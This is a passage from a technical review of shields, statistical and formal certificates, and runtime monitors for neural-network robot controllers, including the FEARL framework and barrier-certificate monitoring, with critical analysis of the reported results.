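In Particle World, the method roughly halved the slowdown, but a run that takes one minute without a shield would still take 13 to 22 minutes. The shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, whereas the permanent shield had changed only 5% to 11% of actions. If the new system corrects about the same share of actions, at least three-fifths of the remaining checks are still unnecessary. One reason is that a box counts as unsafe even if only a tiny part of it contains violations. Another is that the clusters also contain certified space. Smaller boxes would reduce the first kind of waste, but Marabou would have more boxes to check.

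The results for Mapless Navigation look better, but the system gives up part of its guarantee. Corsi, Amir and colleagues skipped the Marabou step there, probably because the proofs would have taken too long. The shield is therefore off in boxes where random sampling found no violation, and some of those boxes may contain unsafe inputs. If the robot meets such an input, it executes the unsafe action unchecked. A permanent shield would have caught that action, so the drop from 4.5 to as little as 1.5 is between two systems that are not equally safe.

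The timed runs also left out the fourth step, the symbolic encoding, because evaluating the formula was slower than comparing the state with the regions directly. The encoding therefore did not contribute to the speed-up, though it might still help an engineer inspect the unsafe regions.

The shield's specification depends on a model of the robot's dynamics, such as how far it moves in one step after a given command. If the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the shield may approve a command that causes a collision. The Marabou proof uses the same specification and so has the same weakness, which means neither can compensate for the other's error.

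The specification also separates safe actions from unsafe ones without identifying which safe action would help the robot reach its target, so the replacement may be a poor choice. For example, a shield might turn a robot away from an obstacle, the network might steer it back, and this could repeat indefinitely.

### Replacing a speed or a steering angle

When a network chooses among five actions, a shield can test the alternatives one by one. If the network instead outputs a speed and a turning rate, there are infinitely many alternatives, so the shield has to compute a new pair of numbers. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a shield for this case that searches for the permitted action closest to the network's output.

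With a single linear limit, there is a simple formula. Suppose an action $u$ is permitted when $a \cdot u \le b$, and the network proposes an action $u_0$ that exceeds the limit. The closest permitted action is

$$u = u_0 - \frac{a \cdot u_0 - b}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a.$$

For instance, a robot near a wall might have to keep its speed plus half its turning rate at or below 0.3. If the network proposes a speed of 0.4 and a turning rate of 0.1, the total is 0.45. The closest permitted pair is a speed of 0.28 and a turning rate of 0.04, so the shield slows the robot down and also makes it turn less. (What counts as "closest" depends on how the engineer weighs speed against turning rate.)

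Real specifications combine many limits, and the permitted actions may form separate groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Kim and colleagues therefore use a numerical optimiser to search for the safe action closest to the network's proposal, and fall back on a logic solver if the optimiser fails. The solver's action satisfies the specification but may be further from the proposal.

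Some collisions still occurred with the shield, and Kim and colleagues attribute them to partial observability. The specification can refer only to what the sensors measure. For example, a range sensor can miss a narrow obstacle between two of its beams. An action can then satisfy every rule and still cause a collision. A proof about the network would not prevent this either, because it would rely on the same incomplete readings.

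Their shield also did not run in real time. Using it only in uncertified regions would lower the average delay, but the slowest steps would be just as slow.

### Whether a safe action always exists

A shield can guarantee safety only if it always has a permitted action to choose. The integer example no longer meets this condition if the second rule requires the output to be below $x$ instead of at most $x$. After a reading of 9, the next output has to be at least 10. If the next reading is 10, the output also has to be below 10, and no integer satisfies both rules.

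A specification with such a conflict is called unrealizable, meaning the environment can force a violation whatever the shield does. Specifications are often unrealizable in practice, according to Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*.

Robots can have the same problem. Suppose a robot must move at least 10 centimetres per step and stay at least 5 centimetres from any wall. If it is facing a wall 12 centimetres away and cannot turn in time, it has no permitted action. Allowing it to stop solves the problem. But if the engineer then adds a rule against standing still, to keep the robot from getting stuck, it again has no permitted action.

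Kim and colleagues check before deployment that a safe action exists in every state, and call a shield that passes "proper". The check also covers rules that depend on earlier steps, such as a ban on driving in loops. In one setting, the shield completed 500 episodes without a failure but did not pass the check.

An engineer can't tell from a bare rejection which rules conflict. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues therefore search for the shortest sequence of readings that leaves the shield with no valid outputs. Their program writes out the specification for $k$ steps and uses a solver to check whether some fixed sequence of readings breaks a rule for every possible sequence of outputs. In a version of the integer example with 2 in place of 10, one step can't cause a conflict, but for two steps the solver returns the readings 1 and 2. An engineer can check this by hand, since the first reading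 requires the next output to be above 1 and the second requires that same output to be below 2.

Sometimes the environment can force a violation sooner by reacting to the shield. In another of their examples, the first reading is 7, and the next reading depends on the shield's output:

- If the output is negative, the next output has to be above 9. A reading of 10 then requires it to be below 10.
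- If the output is zero or positive, the next output has to be at most 9. A reading of 18 then requires it to be above 18.

This takes two steps, while the shortest fixed sequence takes four. The fixed sequence is easier to understand, but some unrealizable specifications have none, so the program can search for both kinds. If it finds a conflict, no shield can exist for that specification. For safety rules, the search that allows reactions will eventually find a conflict if there is one, given enough steps and a solver that can handle the formulas. If it reaches a step limit without finding one, we still don't know whether a shield exists.

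Engineers can repair an unrealizable specification by relaxing a rule or by ruling out some behaviour of the environment. For example, they might assume that a person never walks towards the robot faster than a certain speed. The shield's guarantee then holds only while that assumption is true.

Some newer methods accept a small probability of failure instead. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds a shield around a set of states in which a permitted action keeps the system inside the set with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at each step. The shield replaces any other action. Its guarantee assumes that such a set exists. The risk adds up over time. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000, so a robot that makes ten decisions per second would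 need a much smaller $\varepsilon$.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a second trained network, the safety critic, in place of handwritten constraints. The critic predicts whether the system will stay safe for a fixed number of steps, and the shield changes the proposed action as little as possible to satisfy it. This could help where nobody can write down a good specification. But the critic is also a neural network and can be wrong about inputs its training did not cover. An engineer would have to certify it before using it as the trusted fallback in uncertified regions.

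## Certifying a small module behind a foundation model

Many newer robots run on foundation models, large networks pretrained on huge collections of text and images and then adapted to a task. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the limit of current verifiers at a few hundred neurons, while the learned planners they study often have millions. Splitting the input space into smaller boxes does not help much when even a single box is too hard to verify.

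Engineers can instead split the controller. FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), a framework that Corsi, Kim and Fox presented in June 2026, uses a large model for perception and language, and a network small enough to certify to choose actions. It runs a shield wherever the small network has no certificate.

### A large controller and a small safety module

FEARL's controller turns a camera image and an instruction into a context vector $z$, a list of 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. The safety module is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. It picks the action based on $z$ and readings $s$ from dedicated safety sensors, such as a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser.

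The numbers in the context vector don't need a fixed meaning. In Playground, a simple two-dimensional task, training can use 64 of them in any way that helps. One version of an indoor navigation task has 12 numbers with set meanings: which of three targets to reach, where the targets are, and the robot's own position and heading. Another version uses SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with about 256 million parameters that turns images and instructions into robot actions. FEARL takes the model's internal signal just before the action output and compresses it to 16 numbers.

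The safety rules refer only to the sensor readings, and the safety module has to obey them for every possible context vector. Suppose the context is a single number $z$, which is at most 1, and the module drives forward whenever $10s + z - 4$ is positive, where $s$ is the distance to a wall in metres. For distances up to 0.2 metres, the largest value is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the module never drives forward there, whatever the controller does. If the formula were $10s + 4z - 4$, the largest value would be 2, and the module would break the rule for some contexts. It would then fail the requirement even if the real controller never produced those contexts near a wall.

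This kind of certificate holds even if the large model misreads an instruction or reacts to a manipulated image, because the certificate also covers the resulting vector. Engineers can also retrain the large model without certifying the safety module again, as long as they don't change the module's weights. However, the module has to be safe for many combinations of inputs that make no sense, such as a context that places the robot in the middle of the room while the LiDAR detects a wall 10 centimetres away.

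Other designs divide the work differently. Nath and colleagues take reference paths from the large planner and have a small network steer the robot along them, so the verifier only has to check the small network. For example, if the network is proven to keep the robot within 10 centimetres of its path, any path that stays more than 10 centimetres from every obstacle is safe. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, uses a small foundation model to translate spoken-style commands for a spacecraft into PDDL+, a formal language for planning problems, and protects the spacecraft with a verified shield at run time. In FEARL, the large model can influence every action through the context vector, which gives it more control over the robot's behaviour but makes the small network harder to certify.

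### One LiDAR rule and what it leaves open

The indoor robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. Its LiDAR reading consists of eleven distances, each capped at 3 metres, along rays spaced 18 degrees apart from far left (ray 1) to far right (ray 11). Ray 6 points straight ahead. One of the five rules is

$$s_5, s_6, s_7 \in [0, 0.2] \;\Longrightarrow\; S(s, z) \neq \text{forward} \quad \text{for every } z,$$

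where $S(s,z)$ is the action that the safety module picks. In words, if the three middle rays all measure 20 centimetres or less, the robot must not drive forward. The full set is:

| Rays that all measure at most 0.2 m | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Turn left, forward |
| 4 and 5 | Turn left, forward |
| 5 to 7 | Forward |
| 7 and 8 | Turn right, forward |
| 9 to 11 | Turn right, forward |

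A network that obeys all five rules can still steer the robot into obstacles. At a distance of 20 centimetres, rays 5 and 7 are about 12 centimetres apart, so a chair leg directly in front of the robot may block only ray 6. No rule applies in that case, and the robot may drive forward. The same is true of an obstacle that blocks rays 5 and 6 but not their neighbours.

The rules also fail for an ordinary flat wall. If the robot faces a wall 20 centimetres away, rays 5 and 7 hit it at an angle and measure 21 centimetres, so driving forward is allowed. One step covers up to 6.3 centimetres and can leave the robot about 14 centimetres from the wall. Rays 4, 5, 7 and 8 then all measure less than 20 centimetres, and together the rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, which are the robot's only actions. Unless its body has already hit the wall, the shield has no permitted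 action to switch to. The check that Kim, Corsi and colleagues proposed for "proper" shields, which looks for a permitted action in every state, should catch this problem before deployment.

The rules are too strict in other places. If a robot is driving parallel to a wall 15 centimetres to its left, rays 1 to 3 are below the threshold, so it must not continue straight ahead, although that would be harmless.

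Playground has better rules for its boundaries. The agent moves 1% of the arena's width per step, and within 10% of an edge it must not move towards that edge. It therefore cannot leave the arena without first breaking a rule, so the one-step property implies the closed-loop one. Playground also has obstacles, but no rule covers them. In an outdoor task with a four-legged robot, the rules forbid driving towards a nearby boundary only if the robot's heading is within 45 degrees of the direction to the boundary. A robot heading 50 degrees away from that direction may keep driving, and it gets closer to the boundary with each step.

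All these rules concern physical limits and constraints, which *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls action safety. The paper distinguishes this from decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate in its context, and from human-centred safety. FEARL's designers acknowledge that their rules are limited to action safety, and give the example of a glass cup that a robot should not put down near the edge of a table. A distance sensor cannot recognise a glass cup, so a rule about the cup would have to rely on the large model's perception, which nobody has certified.

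### Which domain the percentages refer to

FEARL certifies the safety module by sampling, with an extended version of ε-ProVe. The extension handles several rules at once and treats the context as a set of inputs for which the rules must always hold. In simulation, the results were:

| Task | Safety inputs | Context inputs | Certified volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 | 64 | 99.4% | 22.7 s |
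| Indoor, custom controller | 11 | 12 | 78.9% | 1,521.6 s |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 | 16 | 91.2% | 2,690.8 s |
| Outdoor | 3 | 128 | 82.7% | 3,271.2 s |

These percentages are probably not shares of all possible readings, although the FEARL paper calls them shares of the input domain. In the indoor figures, distances of 20 centimetres or less make up 1/15 of a single ray's range, so a rule about two rays applies to 1/225 of all readings and a rule about three rays to 1/3,375. The five rules together apply to less than 1% of readings, so a network that broke every rule everywhere would still be safe on more than 99% of them. As a share of all readings, a result of 78.9% would be possible only if the program had stopped without certifying large boxes that are almost entirely safe.

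The percentages almost certainly refer to the rules' own domains, which is how Marzari and colleagues define the safe rate that ε-ProVe returns. If so, the custom indoor module has no certificate for about a fifth of the situations where an obstacle is close enough for a rule to apply. This figure is much more useful than a share of all readings, because most readings describe open space.

The certificates are statistical, although the FEARL paper calls the certified inputs "provably safe". With 3,500 samples per box, ε-ProVe allows up to 0.5% of a certified box to be unsafe. The stated confidence of 99.99% holds for up to about 4,200 boxes. The program could split a box up to 20 times in succession, which in the worst case means about two million tests and a confidence of about 95%. Playground probably involved far fewer boxes, since it took only 22.7 seconds.

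The phrase "for every context" is the weaker point, because up to 0.5% of the combinations of readings and contexts in a certified box may break a rule, and a real controller could produce contexts from that part. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in one of the two tasks in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by rechecking the sampled boxes with the verifier Marabou. The FEARL paper includes no such recheck. One looks feasible, because the safety module has only 64 hidden units, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. But the module has up to 131 inputs, and the earlier recheck took about two hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors.

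### Three bounds on the running system

FEARL comes with three bounds that connect certified volume to what happens while the robot runs. They all use the policy's visiting density $d(x)$, which measures how often the robot encounters input $x$ compared with an even spread over the domain. If visits are spread evenly, $d$ is 1 everywhere. If they are spread evenly over a tenth of the domain and never occur elsewhere, $d$ is 10 in that tenth. Let $D$ be the highest value of $d$, and scale the domain to volume 1. (Since the published percentages refer to the rules' domains, the steps that count here are those on which some rule applies.)

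The first bound limits violations that the shield cannot catch, because they occur in the certified region, where it is off. Call that region $C$ and the set of inputs that break a rule $V$. The share of steps with such a violation is the integral of $d$ over the overlap of $C$ and $V$. The density is at most $D$, and the certificate limits the overlap to a fraction $\rho$ of $C$, so

$$\int_{C \cap V} d(x)\,dx \;\le\; D\,|C \cap V| \;\le\; D\,\rho\,|C|.$$

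This holds with the confidence of the certificate. The second bound applies the same step to the uncertified region $U$, where the shield is on:

$$\int_U d(x)\,dx \;\le\; D\,|U|.$$

The third bound limits how much reward the robot loses because of the shield. With and without it, the robot takes the same actions in $C$, so only steps in $U$ can make a difference. Suppose that replacing one action costs at most $R$ over the rest of the run. A standard result called the performance difference lemma allows us to add up these costs along the unshielded run. A run of $T$ steps spends at most $T D |U|$ of them in $U$ on average, so the expected loss is at most

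$$T\,D\,|U|\,R.$$

Here $R$ can be larger than any single reward. In the indoor task, the robot gets 1 point for reaching its target and loses 0.01 points per step, so one bad replacement can keep it from earning the point and add hundreds of small penalties.

All three bounds depend on $D$, which is probably enormous. A share of steps can't exceed 100%, so the first bound gives no information once $D\rho|C|$ reaches 1. With $\rho$ = 0.5%, that happens when $D$ is about 200. If the Playground controller uses only 90% of the range of each of its 64 context numbers, and its visits are spread evenly within that part, the visited part has a volume of $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.12% of the domain, and $D$ is about 850. Even if it used 92% of each range, the bound would give no information.

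Real controllers use much less of the range than that. In the custom indoor version, three of the 12 context numbers encode which target the robot should reach, so they take only three combinations of values. Visits therefore lie on a set with no volume, so $D$ is infinite and no positive error rate $\rho$ gives a useful bound. A sound proof would solve this problem, whereas more samples per box would not. The proof makes $\rho$ zero in the strict sense that $C$ contains no unsafe input, so the visiting density no longer matters.

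With 21.1% of the volume uncertified, the second bound becomes useless at a lower concentration than the first, when $D$ reaches 4.7. If we ignore the context and count only the eleven LiDAR rays, $D$ reaches that value when the visits stay within 87% of each ray's range.

The third bound is loose even when visits are spread evenly. For the indoor version with SmolVLA, $T$ is 500 and $|U|$ is 8.8%, so the bound is 44 when $D$ and $R$ are both 1. But the total reward for a run always lies between about −5.2 and 1, so the loss cannot exceed about 6.2. FEARL cites this bound to explain why its shield disrupts the policy so little, but the bound, though valid, is too loose to explain that.

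### Why volume does not predict shield use

The simulated runs allow volume and frequency to be compared directly. The override rate in the table is the share of steps on which the shield replaced the proposed action. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Uncertified volume | Override rate | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
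|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 0.6% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 21.1% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 8.8% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Outdoor | 17.3% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% |

The two indoor versions have the same robot, room and rules. The version with SmolVLA has less than half as much uncertified volume as the other, but its shield intervenes more than nine times as often, so choosing between them by certified volume would favor the one that needs more correction.

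The override rate depends on the share of time the robot spends in the uncertified region and how often the network proposes a forbidden action there. The region's volume measures neither. Volume treats the eleven LiDAR distances as independent random numbers, so by that measure three neighbouring rays all fall below 20 centimetres once in 3,375 readings. In a real room, this happens whenever the robot is next to a wall, because one wall blocks all three rays. If the target is near that wall, the robot may spend much of its time there.

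Corsi, Amir and colleagues also warn that the size of the unsafe region need not match the number of interventions. Their results for a similar navigation task show how much that number can depend on chance. They trained five policies that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. The shield was on for 1.3%, 2.1% and 3.4% of the steps with three of the policies, and for 53.1% and 61.7% with the other two.

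Engineers therefore need recorded or simulated runs to predict the load on a fallback, and the prediction applies only to the policy and environment that produced those runs. Certified volume is still useful because it does not depend on where the robot goes. Moving the targets to another part of the room may change the override rate completely, but it does not change the certified region.

### What the shield does to success

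With the shield on, none of the simulated runs had a violation. If each figure comes from 100 runs on each of three seeds, we can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 1%.

The shield hardly affects success in three of the four cases, but with SmolVLA success falls by 11.9 percentage points, from 80.1% to 68.2%. That is difficult to reconcile with the designers' description of "minimal" disruption. If the violation rate is the share of runs with a violation, the shield removed violations from 2.7% of runs, while runs that ended with neither a success nor a violation rose from 17.2% to 31.8%. Most of those runs presumably ran out of time.

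Such a loss is possible even with a low override rate, because 1.13% of 500 steps is five or six replaced actions per run, and they may come at the worst moments. The cause may be the back-and-forth between shield and network described earlier, for example at the corner of a wall, where the rules forbid both turning left and driving forward. The designers have not published an analysis of the failed runs, so this explanation is a guess. Training the policy with the shield switched on might help, since the network could then learn to approach targets without triggering overrides.

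The rules in FEARL are also simple enough for the robot to check on every step. All five LiDAR rules together take 13 comparisons, which is no more work than checking whether a reading lies in a certified box. The shields that Corsi, Amir and colleagues used were slow partly because each encoded 1,000 logical formulas. For FEARL's rules, a permanent shield would need almost no computation and would also catch violations in the 0.5% that the statistical certificate does not cover. The certificate would then mainly be useful for limiting where the shield can interfere.

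### Eighteen runs on a physical robot

FEARL was also tested on the indoor task with a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot made by Hello Robot, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The robot used a natural-language prompt, its position from an external tracker, and its own LiDAR, but no overhead camera image. ε-ProVe certified 77.1% of the domain for this version.

The settings printed for that certificate, 100 samples per box, an error rate of 0.5% and a confidence of 97.6%, are inconsistent. By the sampling formula, 100 safe samples give a confidence of $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or only 39%, for a single box, and below 0.01% for ten boxes at once. Reaching 97.6% for one box would require either about 745 samples or raising the error rate to 3.7%. The printed confidence does match 3,500 samples per box and a million boxes, so it may be left over from a different calculation. Until someone corrects the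 settings, the 77.1% is best treated as a rough estimate of how often random samples passed.

In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its target 11 times (61.1%) and never collided. Without the shield, it also succeeded in 61.1% of runs but collided in 27.8%, or five out of 18. The shield prevented collisions but did not increase the number of successes, so the runs that would have ended in a collision probably timed out instead.

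The results suggest that the shield helps. If it made no difference, all five collisions would fall among the 18 unshielded runs only about 2% of the time. But 18 shielded runs are far too few to establish that the shielded robot is safe. A robot that collides in 15% of its runs would still complete 18 in a row without a collision about one time in 20.

The shield replaced 7.8% of the actions, many times the rate in simulation. The designers call this consistent with the 22.9% of the domain that has no certificate, but the two numbers measure different things, and an override rate of 40% would have been equally possible with the same certificate. They also treat the 61.1% success rate as a drop from the 77.1% certified volume, but a certified volume does not predict how often a robot reaches its target.

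The tracker sometimes gave the wrong position, and the robot then headed for the wrong place but still avoided obstacles. The split should achieve this, because the rules depend only on the LiDAR. Obstacle avoidance therefore relies on correct LiDAR readings, and the processing between the sensor and the network adds further risks. The sensor takes 1,080 measurements per turn, which the software reduces to eleven by averaging a few neighbouring beams at each angle. It discards the beams in between, so the network gets no reading of a thin obstacle that only those beams detect.

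The software also averages each distance over the last three to five scans, which arrive at about ten per second. If a person steps in front of the robot, the average stays above 20 centimetres until nearly all the older scans have dropped out, which can take up to half a second. At the simulated top speed of 0.25 metres per second, the robot covers about 12 centimetres in that time.

When a ray has no valid measurement, the software sets its distance to 3 metres, the value for open space. Glass or a very dark surface can cause a missing measurement, so the robot may treat an obstacle as open space. Finally, the software clips every distance to between 0 and 3 metres. The designers state that the certificate holds for the real robot as long as the processed readings stay within the certified range. Clipping always keeps them there, even when the sensor is broken, so checking that range can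 never detect the fault.

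## Checking certificates while the system runs

Engineers finished all the certificates described so far before the system started running. Much of that work covered states the system would never visit. The alternative is to verify, at every step while the system runs, only the states it could reach in the next few seconds.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use a grid to illustrate how much computation checking at runtime could save. If a check needs 100 points along each axis, covering the whole domain of a system with six state variables takes $100^6$ points, or a trillion, while covering a single path through it takes about 100. The real saving is smaller because nobody knows the path in advance, so the check has to cover every path the system might take over a short period.

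### A border the system cannot cross

Their method checks a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state. Its sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. The function has to meet three conditions:

1. $B(x) \ge 0$ at every starting state.
2. $B(x) < 0$ at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever $B(x) \ge 0$, we have $\nabla B(x)\cdot \dot x + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0$.

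Here $\dot x$ is the velocity of the state under the controller, so the first term is the rate at which $B$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is increasing, with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The third condition therefore lets $B$ fall, but the permitted rate shrinks as $B$ gets smaller and reaches zero at $B = 0$. A system that starts on the positive side stays there, so it never reaches the unsafe states, which are all on the other side.

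Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and must stay at least 0.2 metres away from it. At distance $d$, its controller sets the speed to $0.5(d - 0.2)$. If $B = d - 0.2$, then $B$ changes at a rate of $-0.5B$, so the third condition holds for $\alpha(B) = B$. If the robot starts 1.2 metres from the wall, its margin halves every 1.4 seconds but never reaches zero. Unlike a Lyapunov function, $B$ doesn't have to show that the system approaches a target, so it can also certify a robot that never stops moving.

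Researchers often train $B$ as a ReLU network, which is linear on each of many pieces. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that the system cannot leave the positive side if and only if the velocity never points outwards on any piece the border runs through. Their program finds one piece on the border by repeatedly halving a line between a starting state and an unsafe state. It then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has followed the whole border.

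This check can still take a long time. Ren and colleagues ran it on 24 neural certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Run times ranged from four seconds to 8.6 hours, and the longest run was for a six-variable system whose certificate had only 24 ReLUs. Seven of the 24 certificates were invalid, so skipping the check is not a good option.

### Checking the next few seconds

The monitor that Henzinger and colleagues built repeats the following steps while the system runs:

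1. It observes the current state.
2. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time, the lookahead horizon. For this it needs the equations of motion and the limits on the control inputs, but not the controller itself.
3. If the region contains no unsafe state, nothing can go wrong within the horizon, and the check ends.
4. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe state in the region for a point on the border, and checks the certificate's conditions on the linear piece around that point.
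5. It moves on to neighbouring pieces, whose on/off patterns differ in one ReLU, until it has checked those that overlap the region.
6. If any piece fails, it triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

An unsafe state in the predicted region does not by itself justify a warning, because the region includes every state that any permitted control input could lead to. The controller may never choose the inputs that lead to the unsafe state, and a valid certificate proves that it doesn't.

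The paper leaves a gap between the general method and the version for ReLU networks. The third condition depends on the input the controller chooses, but the monitor has only the limits on that input, and the paper does not explain how the check handles this. Proving the condition for every permitted input would be sound but very strict. The usual definition of a control barrier function requires only that some permitted input satisfies the condition. That check would prove that a safe controller exists, but not that the one on board is safe.

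### Getting the warning out in time

The system keeps moving while the monitor computes. Suppose observations are $\varepsilon$ seconds apart and the fail-safe needs $h$ seconds to take effect. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the warning comes early enough if each check looks $h + 2\varepsilon$ seconds ahead and finishes within $\varepsilon$ seconds.

For example, if a vehicle needs five seconds to stop and a monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, each check has to cover 5.2 seconds. The check that starts at 10.0 seconds finishes by 10.1 and covers the time up to 15.2. The vehicle relies on it until the next result arrives, at 10.2 at the latest, when five seconds of checked driving are left. If the check fails, the warning comes by 10.1. The previous check covers the time up to 15.1, so the vehicle again has five seconds to stop. Someone has to verify the first few seconds before the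 vehicle starts. If a check takes longer than 0.1 seconds, several processors can work on overlapping checks, each with a longer horizon to make up for the delay.

The theorem assumes that the predicted region contains every state the real system could reach, so a wrong mass or an unexpected push can invalidate the result. It also assumes that every check finishes on time. The theorem guarantees only the warning, so safety also depends on a fail-safe that works from wherever the system is. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may react too late if the system is already close to the border. The monitor also has more pieces to check near the border, so checks tend to take longest when the least time is available.

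### A satellite approaching its target

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another and must stay within its line of sight. The state consists of three position and three velocity variables, and the controller sets the thrust every 0.1 seconds. They trained four certificates of different sizes and ran each from 323 random starting states. For comparison, they ran SEEV, an offline verifier, on the whole state space.

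| Certificate (layers × ReLUs per layer) | Offline check | Runs with a warning, 4 s horizon | 12 s horizon | 20 s horizon | Average time per check, 20 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 ms |
| 4 × 8 | Valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 ms |
| 8 × 16 | No answer in 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 | 4.0 ms (7.8 ms in runs with a warning) |
| 16 × 16 | Invalid, 6 s | 5 | 68 | 181 | 4.4 ms (8.9 ms in runs with a warning) |

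The monitor was most useful for the 8 × 16 certificate. The offline tool could not settle it in two hours, whereas the monitor found violations during ordinary runs. (The published counts for this certificate don't add up. At 20 seconds, 142 runs without a warning and 164 with one make 306, not 323.)

Average overhead stayed below 16 milliseconds per step at every horizon, well within the 100 milliseconds between control decisions. However, the theorem requires even the slowest check to finish in time, and the study reports only averages.

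The choice of horizon strongly affects how many runs trigger a warning. With the invalid 16 × 16 certificate, 318 runs finished without a warning at four seconds, but only 142 did at 20 seconds. A pass at the short horizon is therefore weak evidence that the certificate holds a bit further away. If the monitor is sound, though, the satellite was safe throughout those 318 runs, so at least 176 of the 181 warnings at the long horizon came in runs that needed no intervention. A longer horizon gives the fail-safe more time, but it also makes the satellite abandon more approaches that would have gone well.

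Monitoring also can't guarantee that the system will complete its task. Every check may pass for ten minutes before the system reaches a state where the certificate fails and the fail-safe has to take over. An offline proof rules this out before launch, as long as the model is right.

### Testing a certificate against the observed trajectory

Both the monitor and the offline proof use a model of the system, so an error in the model can make both wrong. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the states that the system actually passes through. Its certificates are for systems with random disturbances, and they reverse the earlier scale, so unsafe states have high values of $B$. $B$ is never negative, it is at least 1 at unsafe states, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold,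 the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the value of $B$ at the start.

The monitor tracks the capital of a hypothetical gambler who starts with 1 and bets at each step that $B$ will rise. If $B$ changes by $\delta$, the capital is multiplied by $1 + \lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. When the certificate is valid, no betting strategy has a positive expected profit, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Raising an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run, no matter when the alarm occurs.

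This method controls false alarms well but can miss real danger. To keep the capital from going negative, the monitor limits $\lambda$ to $1/B$, so during a steady rise the capital cannot grow by a larger factor than $B$ does. If $B$ climbs without interruption from 0.1 to 1, the capital reaches 10 at most, and the system may already be unsafe without any alarm. Cao and colleagues note that the monitor tests for evidence against the certificate and does not predict unsafe states. It requires very little computation, taking 0.43 milliseconds per step on a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, where combining it with a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs.

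### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A certificate can also fail because the surroundings change. If someone leaves a machine on a robot's usual route, the old certificate may still count the machine's position as safe. A monitor or a shield could steer the robot around the machine, but it would have to do so on every trip. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead repair the certificate once, and only near the obstacle.

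The method draws a box, called the repair region, around the new unsafe area. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side, so an obstacle one metre wide gets a box five metres wide. Outside the box, the old controller and the old certificate $B$ stay in use. Inside it, the method builds a new certificate $B_{\text{new}}$ and, if necessary, a new controller.

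These systems move in discrete steps, so the third barrier condition becomes $B(\text{next state}) \ge \lambda B(\text{current state})$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. (Lv and colleagues use the opposite sign, but here positive values mean safe, as in the satellite example.)

Their main theorem states that the system avoids both the old and the new unsafe areas forever under three conditions. The old certificate must be valid for the old unsafe areas. The new certificate must be valid inside the repair region for every trajectory that enters it. When a trajectory enters or leaves the repair region, the certificate value must not drop by more than the usual limit for one step.

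To check the last condition, the program computes which states trajectories can cross from and to, and bounds both certificates there. It may multiply the new certificate by a positive number $s$, because this doesn't change the sign. With the same $\lambda$ in both regions, it needs

$$s \cdot \min_{\text{after entry}} B_{\text{new}} \ge \lambda \max_{\text{before entry}} B \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{\text{after exit}} B \ge \lambda s \cdot \max_{\text{before exit}} B_{\text{new}}.$$

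Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, $B$ is at most 0.5 just before entry, and $B_{\text{new}}$ is at least 0.3 just after entry. The first inequality requires $s$ to be at least 1.5. If $B_{\text{new}}$ is at most 0.2 before exit and $B$ is at least 0.4 after exit, the second inequality allows $s$ up to 2.2. So $s = 2$ satisfies both inequalities, and the two certificates are compatible.

The published test is stricter than safety requires, so a repair that fails it might still be safe. Because the new certificate is already non-negative wherever trajectories enter, it would be enough to check that the old one is non-negative wherever they return.

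### How the repair works and how long it takes

The program tries three repairs, starting with the one that needs the least computation and ending with the one that needs the most. It first takes an existing certificate network, stretches or shifts its inputs to fit the new box, and recomputes only the last layer's weights. It finds these weights by solving a linear program over a grid of states, with safety margins on the constraints so that the result also holds between grid points. This step doesn't change the controller, so it can succeed only if the controller already avoids the obstacle. If it fails, the program adjusts the controller and the last layer together. As a last resort, it trains a new controller and a new certificate from scratch inside the box.

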